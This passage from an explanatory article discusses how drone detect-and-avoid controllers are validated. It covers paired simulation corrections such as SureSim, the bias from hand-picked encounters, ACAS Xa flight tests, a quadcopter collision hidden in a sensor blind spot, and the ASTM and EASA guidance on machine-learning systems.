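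In general, let σ_c and σ_e be the standard deviations of the cheap and expensive results, and ρ the correlation between them. With plenty of cheap runs, the method helps if the paired differences vary less than the expensive results do:

σ_e² + σ_c² − 2ρσ_eσ_c < σ_e²

This simplifies to ρ > σ_c/(2σ_e). If both kinds of result vary equally, the correlation has to be greater than 0.5.

### How much SureSim saved, and when it failed

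Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a single photograph. Each estimate used 60 paired results.

The first controller had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and the researchers tested it on other objects. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulations narrowed the confidence interval by about 14 percent, which reduced the number of real trials needed for the same precision by more than 25 percent. For the second controller, a general-purpose robot model tuned on seven objects, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction in real trials was just over 20 percent.

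The saving disappeared when the researchers left out the hardest of the second controller's four starting positions. The robot usually succeeded from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the remaining variation. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and SureSim did no better than the real trials alone.

The robot and the simulator were the same in both cases, so a good correlation over a wide range of tests does not guarantee one over a narrower range. A drone simulator might correctly show that head-on encounters are more dangerous than shallow ones, yet fail to predict which near-head-on encounters end in a collision. A tester who mainly cares about near-head-on encounters should measure the correlation on those encounters alone.

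More simulations cannot make up for a poor simulator. Badithela and colleagues ran up to 50,000 simulations for the second controller, but SureSim's interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000. The remaining uncertainty came from the 60 pairs. Using the same random seed for the real and simulated runs improved the correlation without more real trials, and so did averaging the simulated results over 20 slightly different starting positions.

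SureSim's guarantee requires the real and simulated tests to come from the same distribution. Its robot experiments met this condition only approximately, because most of the simulated objects came from a separate collection. A drone tester comparing two simulators can meet the condition exactly by drawing every encounter from one encounter model.

Rare collisions are harder to check. If a controller collides once in 10,000 encounters, 200 pairs will almost certainly contain no collisions in either simulator. The correction is then zero, but the estimated collision rate could still be too low by up to about 1.5 percentage points.

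### Why hand-picked encounters distort the estimate

The encounters with the lowest margins are the most useful for finding failures, but the tester cannot treat them as a random sample in this calculation. Suppose the 10,000 path-model runs include 100 collisions, and the tester repeats the 200 encounters with the lowest margins at higher fidelity. Those 200 include all 100 path-model collisions, and 180 of the 200 end in a collision in the higher-fidelity simulator. The average difference is (180 − 100)/200, or 40 percentage points, so the formula gives a collision rate of 41 percent. If the other 9,800 encounters are safe in both simulators, the true rate is 180/10,000, or 1.8 percent.

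The formula applies the correction from the worst 200 encounters to all 10,000. To avoid this, the tester can treat the 200 as a separate group that makes up 2 percent of encounters. That group then adds 2 percent of 40 points, or 0.8 points, to the correction, which brings the estimate to the correct 1.8 percent. A random sample of the other 9,800 would provide the correction for that group.

### What flight tests are for

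The Amazon study shows that simulating a flight controller and a sensor on a large scale is now practical. Checking whether such models are accurate still requires flight data.

Katz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flight test. In developmental tests, aircraft fly scripted encounters in controlled airspace. The team developing ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X meant to replace TCAS on airliners, flew 279 such encounters in two major tests. It used the results to correct and validate its simulation tools, learn what pilots thought of the alerts, and identify performance problems.

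Katz and colleagues state that such tests are not meant to prove that a system is safe enough. Cost and safety limit them to a few encounters, in geometries where the aircraft can stay safely apart throughout. Even if the 279 encounters had been a random sample with no failures, they would have supported only the conclusion that the failure rate was no higher than 1.1 percent. The tests can still provide good evidence about the simulator, because each flight supplies many measurements, such as when the system detected the intruder and how closely the aircraft followed the predicted path.

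The second kind is an operational evaluation, in which ordinary pilots fly with the system for an extended period and encounter whatever traffic is there. Nine months of ACAS Xa flights across the United States showed that the logic for warning pilots of nearby traffic and the algorithms for tracking other aircraft needed changes. An earlier TCAS program also found problems with detecting and tracking aircraft, and led engineers to raise the altitude below which the system withholds alerts.

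For a controller like Buffalo's, the first flights could measure the reaction time, the detection range and the lag behind the planned path. The two drones could fly at different heights, so that a failed maneuver does not destroy them, while the software treats them as if they were at the same height. The engineers would then put the measured values into the simulator and repeat the large tests.

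### A collision in a blind spot

Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's study shows what a few real flights can reveal. Their controller steers a quadcopter that weighs a few dozen grams, using three sensors that measure the distance to obstacles ahead, left and right. The controller can change only the heading, and the forward speed stays constant.

The researchers report results for 12 real flights in an area of 1.63 by 2 m. Three flights had no obstacles, three had one fixed obstacle, three had four fixed obstacles, and three had one obstacle that swung like a pendulum. The drone hit an obstacle in one of the four-obstacle flights, although the paper's abstract says there were no collisions under the tested conditions.

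The obstacle was in a gap in the sensors' coverage. Each sensor sits between two propellers and measures along a narrow beam, so it can miss an object in a propeller's path. In the next flight, the researchers moved the goal slightly. The drone had to turn more sharply, which brought the obstacle partly into the right-hand sensor's beam, and the drone avoided it.

One collision in 12 flights gives only a very rough estimate of the collision rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.2 to 38 percent. That flight was useful because it revealed a specific cause. A simulator that treats the drone as a point could not reproduce the collision, however many encounters it ran. A better simulator would include the width of the propellers and the position of each beam, so that the tester could search for other directions in which an obstacle goes undetected.

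The simulation may also underestimate the energy used by an optional weaving motion, which sweeps the sensors over a wider area. Weaving raised energy use by about 1 percent in simulation. In the real drone, the battery voltage fell 1.8 times as far with weaving as without it. Voltage is not a direct measure of energy and the two tests were not identical, but the difference is large enough to investigate.

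The paper's simulated success rates do not apply directly to the drone that flew, because the researchers trained a new network from scratch for the real flights. In crowded simulated areas of 5 by 5 m, the original controller reached its goal in 88 percent of runs without the weaving motion and in 94 percent with it. A direct comparison would require testing the flight network in the same simulated encounters.

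### What detect-and-avoid standards ask for

Like the ACAS Xa program, the main standards for small drones use flights to check the simulation, then use the simulation to estimate the risk. ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Testing Detect and Avoid Systems for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) says that several flight tests may be necessary to validate the models used in fast simulations. Once the models match the flights, the applicant calculates the risk ratios from many simulations and flight tests. The guide also covers tests of individual parts, such as the sensor and the alerting software, and tests of the complete system in simulation and in the real world.

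The guide explains how to show that a system meets ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), known as F3442. F3442 applies to drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots and rarely meet crewed aircraft. It does not prescribe a particular design, so in principle a neural network could qualify.

The Buffalo drones are small and slow enough to fall under the specification. It defines how to measure the risk of collision between two drones but leaves the required values to future work. The testing guide excludes drone-to-drone encounters. The designer of a controller like Buffalo's would therefore have to agree on a target with the aviation authority.

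ASTM's measure for two drones follows the smaller near mid-air collision volume in DO-396, the standard for ACAS sXu, which is the version of ACAS X for small drones. RTCA, the American organization responsible for the standard, announced that it would develop the performance requirements and test procedures jointly with ASTM. According to Katz and colleagues, such standards describe the system's goals, operating environment, required performance and tests, and the ACAS X standards also include the decision logic as computer code. A manufacturer that adopts ACAS sXu therefore starts with logic that the standards committee has already examined, while a designer who trains a new network has to produce the evidence for it independently.

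### What European guidance asks of machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is still developing its rules for machine learning. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA expects them to maintain aviation's current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and prepares the industry for AI that assists people or works with them under their supervision.

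The Buffalo controller fits neither description well. It learned from the outcomes of simulated encounters, which is closer to reinforcement learning, and it has to act within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to intervene. A draft that EASA released for comment in June 2026 is more relevant because it adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. EASA's 2024 guidance covered a narrower range of machine learning, and the agency described it as usable objectives rather than definitive guidance.

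For a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) listed questions that authorities could ask applicants. They include how the applicant verified that the model generalizes and is robust, and whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to depend on the safety risk and on how much the aircraft relies on the AI.

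The 180-angle sweep provides some evidence of generalization, but only under normal conditions, in which both drones react on time and have perfect information. If one drone fails to maneuver in a head-on encounter with a detection range of 8 m, for example, a full left turn by the other gives an idealized miss distance of 1.2 m, which is a collision.

EASA's questions do not specify how many simulations or flights are needed. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that the agency also does not specify the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. An applicant could propose paired simulations and a SureSim-style correction, but would have to persuade the authority that they are suitable.

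EASA also asks how the operator will detect declining performance and unexpected behavior once the system is in service. TCAS and ACAS X already broadcast a report whenever they instruct a pilot to maneuver, and researchers and regulators collect these reports to look for problems. A drone operator could similarly record the predicted and actual separation in every encounter. A growing difference between the two would indicate that the simulator no longer matches the drones in service, for example because a software update has added a delay.
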